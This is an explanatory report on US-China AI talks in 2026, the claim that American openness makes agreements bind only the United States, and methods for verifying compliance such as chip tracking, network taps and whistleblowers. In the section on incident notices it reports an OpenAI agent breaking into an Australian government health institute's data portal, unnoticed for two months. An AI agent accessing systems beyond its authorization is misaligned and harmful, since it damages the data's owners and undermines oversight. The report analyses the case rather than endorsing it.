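# Asymmetric transparency between American and Chinese AI development

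## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

Asymmetric transparency means that outsiders can learn much more about one party's conduct than about the other's. Critics of agreements between the United States and China on artificial intelligence (AI) think that this asymmetry exists between the two countries and puts the United States at a disadvantage. They argue that reporters, leakers, company filings and official disclosures would expose a breach by the American government or an American company, while Chinese secrecy would hide a Chinese breach. In their view, an agreement to slow down, test or limit AI would therefore hold back only the United States.

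### The talks and the objection

The argument became more pressing in autumn 2026 because the two governments had started to agree on things. Their contacts on AI go back to 2023. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), an account from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, traces them through a first session in Geneva in May 2024 and a meeting in Lima that November, where the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed in principle to a new dialogue, but little came of it for four months.

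On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported his summary: the dialogue now existed, it might meet again in two months, and the United States had proposed a system for giving notice of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not say how the system would work. Days later Trump and Xi approved both the dialogue and an incident channel at their summit in Washington, with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

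David Sacks, a top adviser to Trump on AI, dismissed the idea of binding China before the summit began. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The remark reverses "trust, but verify", Ronald Reagan's motto for arms control with the Soviet Union. Sacks drew the contrast himself, saying that nobody could check whether China honored a commitment on AI, unlike in the Cold War.

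Since then the talks appear from the outside to have moved slowly. In early October Kevin Rudd, who chairs the Asia Society, said in the CCTV report that he understood the incident channel was already running. Six weeks later Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* said the channel's details were still to come in the following days. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would "advance" the dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

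The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI; the American government had not published one when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared a day later. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both liked the idea of at least minimal guardrails, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. Bessent reported the most definite result in a television interview after the trip, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* added that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. At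 the end of the month, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The presidents talked about AI at the summit, which fell within the November deadline for the exchange. Whether that met the deadline depends on what counts as an exchange. The accounts in AsiaOne, The Straits Times and VOA don't mention a separate session of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether officials held one. The presidents were next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

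The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and, if Bessent's account is right, to keep people involved in military decisions. None of this limits what either country may build. Sacks was objecting to a slowdown, which he said China had "already rejected". Verifying a slowdown takes far more work than verifying a hotline, and some of the disagreement over verification comes from people having different agreements in mind.

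### Four premises

Two definitions help in taking the objection apart. Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while the other party keeps it. Only secret defection matters for the argument, since a government that tears up a deal in public leaves nothing to detect. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. With these in hand, the critics' case comes to four premises:

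1. An American violation would surface.
2. A Chinese violation would not.
3. Intelligence and technical monitoring cannot close the gap.
4. An agreement would therefore bind only one side.

Sacks's sentence covers only the Chinese half of the claim. He left his audience to assume that Americans would get caught, which is the part Chinese commentators are least willing to grant. The Associated Press reported that before the September summit, an account with links to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only once the United States had shown that safety rules work on its own AI companies.

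The premises can fail separately, and the objection changes depending on which one fails. If an American violation could stay hidden inside a company or a classified program, the two countries would be about equally hard to check. That would be bad news for anyone who wants an agreement, but it would no longer be a reason to think that an agreement would burden only the United States. If Chinese violations leave traces in public material, such as tenders, research papers, company records or commercial satellite images, outsiders may be able to detect them. Findings drawn from such material are called open-source intelligence, and if there is enough of it, Chinese secrecy matters less than the critics believe.

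The claim depends mostly on the premise about monitoring. A state can watch another without its help, using its own satellites, sensors and signals interception, which arms controllers call national technical means. China could be closed in every respect that matters to journalists, leaving the public knowing little, and still be open enough for a treaty if these means and intelligence agents let the American government detect what the treaty forbids.

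The conclusion that an agreement would bind only one side also depends on the assumption that governments keep agreements mainly because they fear exposure. Critics seldom state this assumption. The evidence sections test these premises in turn.

### What there is to see

People who disagree about how visible Chinese AI development is are often looking at different things. One analyst counts chips, another tries out the latest model, and each generalizes. An outsider may hope to see at least four things.

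Inputs are the chips, money and electric power that go into AI. The most discussed input is compute, the processing power available for training and running AI models. Because inputs are bulky and have to be bought, they tend to leave evidence such as invoices and buildings. Capabilities are what the models can do. Outsiders learn about capabilities mostly by using the models, which works well only for models that are on sale. Compliance is whether a party keeps a specific rule. Intentions are what its leaders mean to do next, including whether they would keep following the rule once breaking it became advantageous.

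Testing a model's capabilities does not show whether its developer followed the rules. Suppose every developer must test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for dangerous knowledge of biology before releasing it. An American laboratory can test a new Chinese model itself the day it comes out and learn in some detail how good it is at biology, but not whether the Chinese developer ran the required test. The laboratory also will not learn which models the developer's staff are using. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, can involve more advanced models than any the public sees.

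The military understanding from Shenzhen shows the same difficulty more clearly. A foreign intelligence service might watch a test of a drone that can find and strike a target with no operator. But whether a person takes part in the decision to launch a major operation depends on command procedure and perhaps a software setting, so a country could have the same drone whether it keeps the promise or breaks it.

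A model's capabilities are still some evidence of the compute used to train it. If a treaty capped that compute, and a Chinese company then released a model far better than the cap should allow, American officials would have reason to ask questions. They would also have to rule out other explanations, such as better algorithms or distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which lets a company get better results from less compute. Whether Chinese firms have used distillation this way is already disputed. Three American agencies accused six of them of it on 8 September, and China called the accusation groundless, as Lim and Kok reported.

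How much has to be visible depends on the promise. Four kinds come up in the debate, and they differ a great deal.

An *incident notice* is a duty to warn the other government when something goes wrong. Lim and Kok quote Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, who thinks such a mechanism can start without strategic trust because it only assumes that both sides are vulnerable. A government can easily tell when its calls go unanswered, as happened to US officials after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Compliance is harder to check when the other side has not noticed the incident. In June 2026 an agent of the American company OpenAI broke into a data portal of an Australian government health institute. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for two months, until a review in August, and told the Australians on 10 September, according to 陈. A government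 warned that late could not easily tell whether the other side had concealed the incident or had been unaware of it.

A *release test* requires developers to examine a model before releasing it to the public. Outsiders can see the release but not the examination, so to check it they need the records, a witness, or a chance to repeat the test. The rule also does not cover models that are never released. The exchange of best practices that Bessent described in November is even weaker, because neither side can really violate it.

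A *compute cap* concerns physical equipment. A large data center needs land, cooling and a great deal of power, and whether a country could hide one anyway is an engineering question with its own evidence. But the wording of the cap affects what inspectors would have to check. A limit on the total stock of chips restricts inputs, while a limit on the size of any single training run restricts how the chips are used. That use is harder to see, because a data center can be used to train a forbidden model one month and to run a chatbot for customers the next, with little change visible from outside.

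A *research ban*, which might forbid work on systems that improve themselves, is the hardest case to verify. A few dozen people could do the forbidden work using a modest share of an existing data center, and the work might not lead to a product. Without an inspector on site, only a leak, a defector or an intercepted message would reveal it, so the difference between an open and a closed society should matter most here.

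So whether the United States can verify compliance depends on what it is trying to verify. A critic who doubts it can verify a research ban and an advocate who believes it can verify an incident notice may both be right.

### The chance of cheating when nothing has come to light

Most of the time a monitor will find nothing. How reassuring that is depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the other party would learn of a violation in time to matter, so violations uncovered only by historians don't count.

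Call the detection probability *d*, and let *p* be the chance of cheating that an observer assumed before looking. Assume too that there are no false alarms, so that a party that keeps the agreement never looks guilty. The chance that the party is cheating, given that nothing has turned up, is then

**p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

The top of the fraction is the chance that the party cheats and gets away with it. The bottom is the chance that nothing turns up, whether or not the party cheated. If *p* = 0.2, the party cheats in 200 out of 1,000 such agreements. With *d* = 0.8, the monitor catches 160 of those and misses 40. Nothing turns up in those 40 or in the 800 honest cases, so the chance that the party cheated when nothing turned up is 40 out of 840, or about 5%.

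To represent the critics' picture in the formula, we can set *d* at 0.8 for American violations and 0.3 for Chinese ones, with *p* at 0.2 for both. After a year with no detected violations, Chinese officials should put the chance of American cheating at about 5%, and American officials should put the chance of Chinese cheating at about 15%. If satellites and spies raised *d* for Chinese violations to 0.6, the 15% would fall to about 9%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *d* for either country.

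| Assumed chance of cheating (*p*) | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.6 | *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 17% |

The starting assumption affects the result about as much as the monitoring does. An observer who starts at *p* = 0.5 and has good monitoring (*d* = 0.8) ends up at 17%, which is more suspicious than one who starts at 0.2 and has poor monitoring. Sacks's sentence describes both a high *p* (no trust) and a low *d* (no verification). Better satellites can address only the lack of verification.

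The assumption of no false alarms is generous. In practice, an alarm may be wrong, or the accused government may be able to deny a correct one. Suppose that a monitor with *d* = 0.3 also raises an alarm in one honest case out of ten. With *p* = 0.2, only about 43% of alarms would be correct, and a government would have to decide whether to abandon a treaty on that evidence.

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but monitoring is meant to lower it. Suppose a country gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if the other side catches it, both measured against keeping the deal. It does better on average by cheating when *d* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, this threshold is 0.5. An American government with a 0.8 chance of being caught would then keep the agreement and a Chinese government with a 0.3 chance would not, as the critics conclude. If the Chinese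 figure were 0.6, both would keep it, despite the remaining asymmetry. The agreement binds only one side when the threshold falls between the two countries' detection probabilities.

The threshold depends on the subject. For a decisive military advantage, *G* may be so large that no realistic monitoring would deter anyone. It may be small, or even negative, where the danger is that a country loses control of its own systems. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says in the report by 陈 that no country wants AI to take over. A government that really believes a forbidden experiment could end that way has a reason not to run it, whether or not anybody is watching.

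## The case that openness binds only the United States

Sacks put the objection in one sentence, but others had made it at more length earlier in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* is the fullest version, written by Michaela Dodge, a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say that China wants arms control on AI for two reasons.

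The first reason they give is that Beijing means to cheat. Chinese leaders, they argue, can count on the rule of law to make Americans obey a treaty, "more or less", and on party members to make sure nobody in China does. The second reason is that China trails in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They say China does the same in trade, where it enjoys access to markets whose courts enforce treaties but uses state power to stop its partners from enforcing anything in return.

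Inspectors would be little help, on this account, because a model that drafts legal briefs can also write phishing emails, and an inspector would find the same equipment either way. (According to a footnote, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section that contains this point. The ideas came out of a conversation between the model and one of the two, and they edited the text.)

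A week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China*, which describes two ways a treaty can hurt a country that keeps it. Another country may leave openly, as Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around its tonnage limits. Or another country may stay in and cheat secretly, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after 1972. The institute thinks an AI treaty would be vulnerable to both. It argues that inspectors could measure a battleship, but a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research program that keeps the rules looks the same as one that breaks them.

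Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has the most direct experience of such talks. He led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Joe Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, before the same summit, that any agreement limiting China would be "impossible to verify" and that China would probably not keep it. Most of his reasons concern motive. He estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States and says its leaders think they can catch up. Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. He says the Americans sent technical experts to the Geneva talks in 2024, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026)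 describes that meeting similarly.

All this bears on *p*, the assumed chance of cheating. For the claim that nobody could verify an agreement, McGuire offers no separate argument.

The combined case is that by signing, the United States would give up an option to cheat that China would keep. Even if American leaders were no more honest than Chinese leaders, they would have to get past judges, legislators, reporters and company staff whom they do not control, whereas Chinese leaders would only have to decide to cheat.

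### How an American breach would come out

According to an essay in Lawfare, courts, companies, researchers, journalists, civil society groups and local communities all contest AI policy in the United States. In China, the essay argues, experts may advise and citizens may complain online within state limits, but neither can form an independent source of pressure. The essay is about how the two countries make policy, but many of the same American groups would also catch a violation.

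An American judge can order a company to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit and can rule against the government, whereas Chinese judges work under the leadership of the Communist Party. But American courts can enforce a treaty only where it has the force of domestic law, which often takes an act of Congress. They could not enforce the unwritten promise from Shenzhen about military decisions. The safety pact that Trump signed with technology executives in September 2026 is also voluntary. It is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* (2026).

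Congress can summon officials and executives and demand their records. China's legislature does not investigate the party leadership, and American legislators have no power over Chinese companies. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, still wrote to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI days after the September summit. He requested documents on their work toward self-improving systems and asked whether they would accept outside inspectors under a treaty. He conceded in the letters that full answers were unlikely, according to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor capabile să se îmbunătățească singure*.

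Reporters in the United States regularly obtain information that companies and officials have not announced. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* recounts how The Information, a technology news site, revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed in private to stress-test each other's models. Bloomberg published a June 2026 letter in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, which allowed Dodge and Hochberg to cite it. Chinese business reporters break corporate news too, but censors can stop a story about a state program.

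Employees matter most when a forbidden activity leaves no building or invoice as evidence. On 8 September, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", CBS News reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. A month later, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that self-policing was no substitute for law.

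These people could speak in public, while a Chinese engineer who exposed a state program could expect prosecution. But the American cases are weaker evidence than they look. Coxon and Robinson had already left when they spoke, and the three researchers had lost their jobs. In these reports they warn about risks and complain about rules, but none of them reveals a hidden program, which is what a treaty monitor would need them to do. An American who revealed a classified program would also risk prosecution.

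Securities law applies to companies, not governments. A company whose shares trade on an American exchange must tell investors about matters that affect its value, and executives who lie about them risk lawsuits or prison. The company would probably have to disclose a treaty breach that could cost it billions. But most privately held companies don't have to publish accounts, and a secret government program has no shareholders. Some Chinese companies must also disclose information to investors. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, so it reports to regulators in both places.

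The number of these channels strengthens the critics' case. Suppose each of the five independently had only a 30% chance of exposing a breach. The chance that at least one would expose it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, compared with 30% in a country with only one such channel. These figures are invented, but they show how several unreliable channels could together expose breaches fairly reliably.

In practice the channels are not independent. A reporter usually needs a source inside the company, and a congressional committee or a plaintiff often starts from what the reporter published. If all five channels depend on the same engineer talking, the chance that at least one of them works is no higher than the chance that the engineer talks.

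### What the complying party stops learning

Dodge and Hochberg add that keeping a treaty puts a party at a growing disadvantage. It stops working on the restricted technology and so learns less about it, while a cheater goes on learning. They say this happened to the United States under earlier arms control treaties, but they don't name a weapon for which it did.

The argument is still plausible, and it also applies to detection. To recognize hidden work, a monitor has to know roughly how many people it takes, which chips it uses, and what its early results would be. If the United States banned research on self-improving systems for ten years, it would have few people left with recent experience of that research. Its chance of spotting a Chinese program (*d* in the earlier formula) would fall just as the gain from cheating undetected (*G*) rose.

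How much learning a country gives up by keeping a promise depends on what it promised. A duty to report incidents would not stop anyone from learning, and a duty to test models before release would add to what the testers know. A compute cap would block only what developers could learn above the cap. The research ban would block the most learning. A treaty could reduce that loss by allowing defensive research, but a cheater could then call its program defensive.

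### Who holds the view in Washington

In Congress the view mostly appears as distrust of China. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said of a one-year trade commitment that the Chinese often "don't live up to their commitments", according to Kharon. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor after the May 2026 summit that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and that talks on AI would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Neither man claimed in these remarks that openness would hurt Americans more than the Chinese.

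The exiled Chinese dissident Jianli Yang (2025) made that kind of claim about trade. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in autumn 2025, he wrote that the American concessions were transparent and measurable, while the Chinese pledges were vague and hard to monitor. Part of his complaint is about drafting, since a vague pledge is hard to check in any country and negotiators can fix that by writing a precise one.

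Sacks has held several positions on this. PC Gamer reported that while he was Trump's AI czar, he played down chip smuggling by saying that server racks weigh two tons and that it was "very easy" to verify that they were where they should be. In May 2026 he thought talks with China were worth exploring but expected limited results, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. By September he was telling CBS News that if the United States paused, the Chinese "will race ahead". These statements are compatible if he thinks outsiders can track American hardware but not whether China keeps a promise to slow down, though "we can't verify" is a broader claim than that.

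Congress has no settled view. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor they were open to talks. In September, Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on guardrails for frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Beall, a self-described skeptic of broad cooperation, grants in Townhall (2026) that Chinese companies cheat and steal chips, but still wants the two governments to coordinate on a few dangers that cross borders.

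The critics mostly object to binding limits, not to talks. The R Street Institute wants crisis channels and voluntary norms. McGuire accepts a dialogue confined to safety, and in October he said it could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*. Some supporters of the talks take a similar position. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical practices and reject anything resembling an arms control deal.

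An essay in War on the Rocks suggests why a binding deal would struggle in Washington even with decent monitoring. Each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets. If negotiators limit these measures to protect those secrets, some doubt remains, and opponents at home can use it to demand more assurance.

### Enforcing a rule and exposing a breach

Dodge and Hochberg write mainly about enforcement, while the R Street Institute worries about detection, and either can happen without the other. A judge can stop a company from breaking a rule without the public hearing of it, and a newspaper can expose a breach that no court will punish. From Beijing's perspective, American enforcement lowers *p*, while exposure raises *d*.

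American enforcement is weakest when the president orders the breach. The Justice Department can prosecute a company that breaks the rule, but its prosecutors work for the president. Dodge and Hochberg write that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" under past treaties. That is a strong claim, because the government can classify its own programs.

Routine disclosure by American AI developers is less consistent than the list of channels suggests. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Trump administration canceled requirements that AI developers share safety test results with the federal government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could set up a channel for AI incidents, both would have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically.

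The historical examples also prove less about secrecy than they seem to. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty, as Dodge and Hochberg say themselves, but lacked the will to act, so better monitoring would not have helped. No one needed inspectors to learn that Japan had left the naval treaty, either. The R Street Institute claims that a compliant AI program looks just like a cheating one. If so, American violations would be as hard to detect as Chinese ones, and the institute should worry about both.

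As evidence that China gets around American chip controls, Dodge and Hochberg cite fraud charges in Singapore and a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. In April 2026, Moolenaar's evidence for Chinese smuggling, in House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), included a $2.5 billion case that the Justice Department had announced. Outsiders learned about the conduct in each instance, and in one they did so from the Chinese buyers' public documents.

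However, McGuire counts remote access to American chips through the cloud as a loophole in the export controls, so the buyers in the tenders were not hiding a breach. A military laboratory hiding a treaty violation would have more reason to keep its purchases out of public tenders.

McGuire wants tighter export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then be much more likely to keep an agreement, because it would fear "detection and reprisal" by a United States with superior AI. He may not intend it, but his argument implies that Chinese opacity depends partly on how well the United States can monitor China, so an agreement that is impossible to verify today might become verifiable.

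Reprisal matters as much as detection. If the loss from getting caught is three times the gain *G*, the detection probability needed to deter cheating drops to 0.25, so even the critics' low figure of 0.3 for Chinese violations would be enough. But a country two years behind may also have more to gain from catching up in secret, which would raise *G*. McGuire does not discuss this.

Dodge and Hochberg's second reason is that China is behind, which has nothing to do with transparency. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. A cap on each country's total compute, set well above what China has, would at first restrain only the United States, even if both countries complied and could see everything the other was doing. Negotiators would have to address this imbalance when they set the level of the cap, because monitoring would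 not change it.

The point about undetected violations still holds. Suppose investigators uncover ten violations. If they catch about one in three, there were about 30 in all; if they catch one in twenty, there were 200. An American official cannot tell from the ten cases alone which total is closer, and the cheaters who got caught may have been the careless ones. A Chinese official reading about American scandals likewise cannot tell how many violations went undetected or whether the known cases are typical.

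## The case that China can be observed well enough

People who think the United States could monitor China well enough mostly agree with the critics that it should not rely on trust, but they disagree among themselves about what it should rely on instead. Verification researchers want to gather enough physical and human evidence for a treaty to hold between governments that expect each other to cheat. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and others who favor modest talks have set binding treaties aside for now. They ask only that each government know what the other fears from AI and how the other is responding to those fears.

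### Six layers of evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) assume that a whole government may be hiding a violation, with help from its chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers. They consider only violations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller ones might go undetected.

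In their design, each country confidentially declares its large computing clusters and what it runs on them. The other side then has four things to check:

1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. That work follows the rules.
3. The declared data centers are not doing other work as well.
4. There are no hidden data centers.

A careful cheater will exploit the weakest check, so the detection probability (*d*) for the whole system is roughly that of its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but find only 30% of hidden data centers, the cheater will build a hidden data center, and *d* is 0.3. Several independent layers of detection would raise *d*, as with the American channels of exposure. Two layers that each find 30% of hidden data centers would together find 51%.

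Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle handle all four checks. In one layer, security features inside each chip would make it run only approved software, which could keep a signed record of the chip's work. A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let an inspector's program test a Chinese model and report only "pass" or "fail", so neither side would see the other's secrets. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing.

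Two more layers would use separate devices. Network taps would copy the data that chips send each other, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work. Analog sensors would measure something simpler, such as electric power. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, then estimate how much computing all the declared work needed. Power use beyond what that computing explains would suggest undeclared work.

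These three layers need Chinese consent, because somebody has to enter Chinese data centers to install the equipment or check it for tampering. For chips designed in China, the Americans would also need to be confident that the designers had not built in a way around the security features.

The last three layers rely on people. Large models have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. In a whistleblower program, employees could see some of what their employer had declared and would regularly meet inspectors in person, where they could report a lie. In interviews, inspectors would ask staff a narrow set of questions and look for inconsistent answers. Both methods depend largely on the host government's cooperation. Without Beijing's consent, Washington could offer rewards to Chinese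 whistleblowers but could not arrange the regular meetings.

National intelligence is the only one of the six methods that may work without any cooperation, though Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear. They treat satellite images and open-source intelligence, which also need no permission, only as supplements because a government could evade them. But the evasion itself can be exposed. For example, a government that built a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and someone there might reveal the project.

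The six layers are not fully independent, because a government can weaken all three human layers at once by confining a violation to a few carefully vetted people and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect that as AI takes over more engineering work, there will be fewer people to question.

### What inspectors could use now

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cataloged dozens of methods and estimated how feasible each one is and how long it would take to design and put into use. "High" feasibility means that they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems within a year. "Low" means that the method is a very difficult technical project or is politically hopeless. The last column below follows from how each method works.

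| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | Possible without Chinese consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year | Yes |
| Spies, leaks and other human sources | High | Under 1 year | Mostly |
| Counting chips inside data centers | High | Under 1 year | No |
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year | No |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer distant servers | High | 2–4 years | No |
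| Tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that monitors the chip | Medium | 2–5 years | No |

The ratings measure how ready each method is to use, not how likely it is to catch a violator. Satellites are rated "high" because they already exist, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that images could be used to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. For their estimates, they assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Governments that have not yet defined "minimal guardrails" would probably take longer.

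They advise tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. When they wrote, fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced AI chips, and a government that already had chips could hide them among other computers. They think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but less reliably than tracking would. Tracking Chinese-made chips from the factory would require inspectors in Chinese plants.

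One of their preferred methods needs no new chips. Inspectors would divide a data center into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a slow one to the outside. A pod could still answer users' questions in text, which takes little data, but it could not usefully join a large training run because the chips in such a run exchange far more data than the slow connection can carry. Inspectors would check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, without needing to see any code.

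Scher and Thiergart want monitoring to make cheating much harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. This would help even if nobody caught the cheater, because a country that has to train slowly on scattered chips gains less from cheating (a lower *G* in the earlier calculation). A smaller chance of detection is then enough to deter it.

Much of this technology is missing partly because few people have tried to build it. Baker and colleagues reported that most of the open problems they list were getting little or no work in early 2025. The funding they identified was $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of chip-monitoring devices, and between $2 million and $10 million announced in 2025 for this and related work.

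### Visibility without verification

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach. He proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead, in which each government would reduce the risks from its own AI because it thinks this serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two would meet to compare threats and methods. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

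He says the talks should produce "mutual awareness". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, who draws on his argument in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, calls it "mutual visibility". Both think that leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume there are none and race harder.

Sheehan expects Americans to question a Chinese official who says that he takes a risk "very seriously", rather than take him at his word. Someone whose colleagues have tested a model for signs that it evades human control can explain how they did it and what went wrong, but without such tests he will struggle to answer. The Americans would come away with more confidence in what the Chinese understand, though not in what they intend.

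Such talks would change *p*, the assumed chance of cheating, but barely affect *d*. They could also raise *p*, if they showed that the Chinese had given a danger little thought. And a government can understand a risk and still run the forbidden experiment. Sheehan admits that understanding doesn't guarantee action, and he would combine what is learned from the talks with an analysis of China's interests.

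What the Americans learn also depends on whom China sends. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, to the first meeting. He could speak with authority, but American testers would learn little about testing unless Chinese engineers came too.

In a July 2026 commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend an exchange of technical practices that would cover a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Neither side would promise anything in return, so there would be no compliance to verify. If a Chinese team presented a method for testing models, American testers could try it themselves, and they would benefit from a good method even if the Chinese never used it.

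Their model is Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control. The promise about military decisions that Bessent reported from Shenzhen may be similar.

Exchanges carry a risk, because a good test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

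### Why Chinese companies show their work

China's best-known AI developers are companies, and unlike weapons laboratories, they need outsiders. Customers want to try a model before they build a business on it, and foreign customers can often choose an American one instead. Investors want figures, and researchers often want to publish under their own names. A company that hid everything would find it harder to attract any of them.

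Open-weight models are the clearest example. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and test the models and find faults that the developer might prefer to keep quiet. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that almost all Chinese models are open, because the developers want them embedded in technology at home and abroad. They cite an evaluation in which one such model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

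A monitor can get all this information without a treaty or a spy, and can also use it to learn who works on what. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who can contribute to frontier AI or to making its chips. A secret project would probably have to recruit some of these experts, and their papers are one way to identify them.

But companies publish what helps them sell, and safety test results often don't. Over the past year, only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI reported by The Korea Times. The other five may have run tests without publishing the results, or may have run none. Academic publishing looks stronger, as Concordia found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April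 2026.

Beijing can also override the companies' interest in openness. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes a move toward requiring China's most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. If that happens, outsiders will first lose access to the models they most need to examine.

Companies have commercial reasons to reveal their products, but not secret state projects. The developer of a popular open model could work on such a project without changing anything the public sees. Baker and colleagues note that tests of public products would miss a disinformation operation or a cyberattack system.

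### What the critics can still say

The critics can reply that the best layers either don't exist yet or need Chinese permission, and the researchers largely agree. Baker and colleagues say that governments could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until the technology improves substantially. Scher and Thiergart say that most of their methods need years of development and that verification requires some participation by the monitored country. Without that participation, the United States would have to rely on the intelligence services, satellites and public sources it already has.

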